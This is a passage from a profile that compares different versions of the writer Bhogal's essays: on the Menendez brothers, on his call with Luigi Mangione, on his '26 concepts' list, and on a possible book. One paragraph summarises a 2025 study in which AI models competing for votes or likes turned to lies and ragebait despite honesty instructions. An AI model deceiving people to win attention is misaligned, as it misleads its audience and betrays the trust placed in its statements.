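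*How Empathy Makes Us Cruel and Irrational*, the newsletter version, is much longer. In both versions, Bhogal says there was no good evidence of abuse and casts doubt on two newer items: a letter that Erik supposedly wrote to a cousin before the murders, and a sworn statement by a former boy-band member that the brothers' father had raped him. But he describes the evidence behind the brothers' original claims only in *The Prism*. It included a medical report of an unexplained throat injury that Erik had at seven, nude photographs of the boys, and testimony from their cousin Diane Vandermolen that Lyle had told her about the abuse when he was eight. Bhogal calls her testimony the strongest of any friend or relative, then discounts it because Lyle had repeatedly tried to get friends to lie for him. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that she lied. The UnHerd version doesn't mention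 her testimony.

The shorter version also makes one experiment sound worse than it was. Bhogal writes in UnHerd that people who empathised with a poor student "acted cruelly" towards her rival in a contest, while in *The Prism* he explains that they made the rival eat more hot sauce.

In May 2025 a judge reduced the brothers' sentences, which made them eligible for parole. The parole board denied them both that August.

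### Luigi Mangione

One of Bhogal's examples of spiteful empathy in the Menendez essay was that many people on social media were celebrating the death of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. A gunman had killed Thompson on 4 December 2024, and UnHerd published the essay on 7 December. Two days later, police arrested Luigi Mangione, and Bhogal found that he knew the suspect.

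Journalists rang him constantly. He gave interviews, though he later wrote that he had found it hard to say anything coherent. He published his full account, *Thoughts on Luigi Mangione*, in *The Prism* on 22 December. The Free Press ran a version on 23 December, his first piece there, and UnHerd ran "When I met Luigi Mangione" on 24 December.

By Bhogal's account, Mangione emailed him on 6 April 2024 to say he was a longtime fan and had bought a founding membership for $200. The membership entitled him to a two-hour video call. They spoke on 5 May, but Bhogal doesn't say for how long.

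Mangione was on holiday in Japan, which he thought was full of "NPCs", a term from video games for people who don't think for themselves. He said he had run to fetch the police for a man having a seizure in the street, and that on the way back the officers stopped at every red light, even when the road was empty. His main concern was agency, or people's control over their own lives. He worried that technology companies were taking it away, and he admitted to losing whole afternoons to scrolling. Bhogal's essays on intellectual obesity, NPCs and gamification had particularly struck him.

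Bhogal recommended Stoicism to Mangione and told him not to automate any task he wanted to get better at. They also discussed Ted Kaczynski, who features in the gamification essay and who Mangione thought belonged in jail but deserved to be taken seriously. Their one real disagreement was over inherited trauma, which Mangione believed in and Bhogal considers pseudoscience. Afterwards Mangione bought Bhogal a six-month subscription to a reading app. On 10 June Mangione asked for help curating his social media feed. Bhogal sent him an article and never heard from him again.

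Bhogal doesn't claim to know the motive. He noticed no sign of mental illness or back pain, two explanations circulating at the time, but he thought Mangione felt alienated. He says that after the initial shock he wasn't surprised, because great kindness and great cruelty often come from the same "crazed impulsivity". He had just made a similar argument about the Menendez brothers, but it fits this case badly, because later in the same essay he calls the killing a "meticulous assassination" that involved forged documents and days of evading the police.

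He condemns the murder outright and also argues that it was pointless. UnitedHealthcare's net profit margin was 6.11 percent, about half the average for large American companies. If its parent company had spent all its profit on healthcare, it could have paid for only about 9.3 percent more. Bhogal concludes that high costs come from a system that no one controls and are "ultimately no one's fault".

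The profit figures are good evidence against the view that insurers' profits explain America's medical bills, but they don't show that managers have no say over which claims to refuse. In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for a type of care older patients need after leaving hospital had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. A change that fast suggests that somebody made decisions. Bhogal's case against vigilantism doesn't depend on this point.

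Bhogal is the only source for what was said on the call. He gives the remark about Kaczynski as "something like" what Mangione said. The emails and messages would be easier to check, but he mostly paraphrases them. He also warns that he is a poor judge of social cues and has liked every subscriber he has met by video, so his impression that Mangione was unusually nice is weak evidence. The claim that the June message was Mangione's last known online communication comes second-hand from a *New York Times* journalist.

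The versions also differ on that message. In UnHerd, Bhogal sends the article "rather than accepting a call", which suggests Mangione had asked to speak to him. In *The Prism*, he mentions no such request, but wonders what would have happened "had I answered his call", by which he seems to mean a cry for help. An editor may have taken the metaphor literally.

One commenter under the newsletter version accused Bhogal of exposing a private conversation for clicks and of calling Mangione a murderer before any trial. Bhogal did withhold some details, including the personal experiences behind Mangione's views on trauma. The complaint about calling him a murderer is fair, at least about one sentence, though elsewhere Bhogal is careful to write "alleged". In August 2026, WNYC reported that Mangione had pleaded guilty in federal court and that a state case was still pending.

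### The Year of Slop

UnHerd (2026) published Bhogal's *How to Navigate the Year of Slop*, a list of 26 concepts, on New Year's Day. Bhogal uses "slop" to mean the thoughtless content that now fills the internet. The list had appeared four days earlier in his newsletter, *The Prism*, as *26 Useful Concepts for 2026*, with the same ideas in a different order and slightly different wording. UnHerd's version is sometimes harsher. For example, the rewards of claiming a disability "outweigh" the stigma in *The Prism* but "vastly outweigh" it in UnHerd.

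Many entries are about politics or self-improvement. "Coyote's Law" warns against giving the government any power you wouldn't want your enemies to have. "Cammarata's Razor" advises readers to write down what they would do with ten times more agency, then do it. In the last entry, "Munger's Latticework", Bhogal also defends the format, arguing that people should learn many competing theories because each one reveals the blind spots in the others.

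AI comes up in five of the 26. In "Slopaganda", Bhogal says that AI now writes more online articles than people do, and that research increasingly finds it more persuasive than people. He concludes that in a world of unlimited propaganda, whoever has the most of it will win.

The first claim was about right. In October 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI was producing roughly half of new articles, though people had written 86 percent of those that ranked in Google's search results. The claim about persuasion is better supported. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss politics with AI models, and found that the models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

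"Moloch's Bargain" takes its name from a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou. Bhogal reports that AI models competing for votes or likes turn to lies and "ragebait", even when told to stay honest. If chatbots learn that they have to lie to get our attention, he asks, "is the AI misaligned, or are we?" His question implies that people reward lies. They may well do so, but the experiment can't show it. The voters and social media users in the study were themselves AI simulations, so the models learned what appeals to other models.

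In "Artificial Intimacy", Bhogal says that a third of British adults use chatbots for emotional support, and he asks whether numbing their loneliness will leave people more isolated. The figure appears to come from a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a third of respondents had done so at least once in the past year but only 8 percent did so every week.

The other two entries are more cautious. Under "Amara's Law", the idea that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones, he says AI could be both a bubble and the most transformative technology since fire. Under "Scientometric Bubble", he expects AI to worsen the flood of weak academic papers.

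At the end of the newsletter version, but not the UnHerd one, Bhogal announced that in 2026 his paying subscribers would finally allow him to turn the blog from a "side-hustle" into a full-time job, and that he aimed to publish once or twice a week. He also promised to write everything himself, without AI. To reassure paying subscribers, he planned to bring back seasonal video chats in which they could ask him to justify any sentence on the blog. The chats are a reasonable test of whether he understands and stands by his work, though a writer could also justify sentences that a chatbot had drafted. By mid-March, he had published nothing more on the blog.

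### Is there a book?

Bhogal didn't mention a book in those plans, but he had been working on one. In both *The Prism* and UnHerd, he says he didn't notice Mangione's disappearance because he had largely left social media at the end of summer 2024 "to focus on my book". He doesn't say what the book is about. In January 2024 he had introduced himself to UnHerd's readers as a writer "working on a catalogue of humanity's wisest ideas". He may have meant the book, but the description also fits his lists.

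The other evidence is Hachette India's author page for him, since publishers don't usually make one for somebody they have no book with. Hachette India also sells books from Hachette's British companies, so any book could come from one of those. The biography on the page mentions his "popular Substack", so it probably dates from 2022 or later. It leaves out UnHerd, so it may predate June 2023, when he began publishing there. If both dates are right, Hachette was interested in him at least a year before he withdrew from social media to write.

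All of this is guesswork, because the page has no title, imprint or publication date. It suggests a connection with a publisher but doesn't establish that a book is coming. Bhogal's own remark is better evidence that he was writing one in 2024, but it doesn't show that he finished it or had a publisher. Writers usually advertise a forthcoming book in their author biographies, but his at UnHerd and The Free Press mention only the newsletter.
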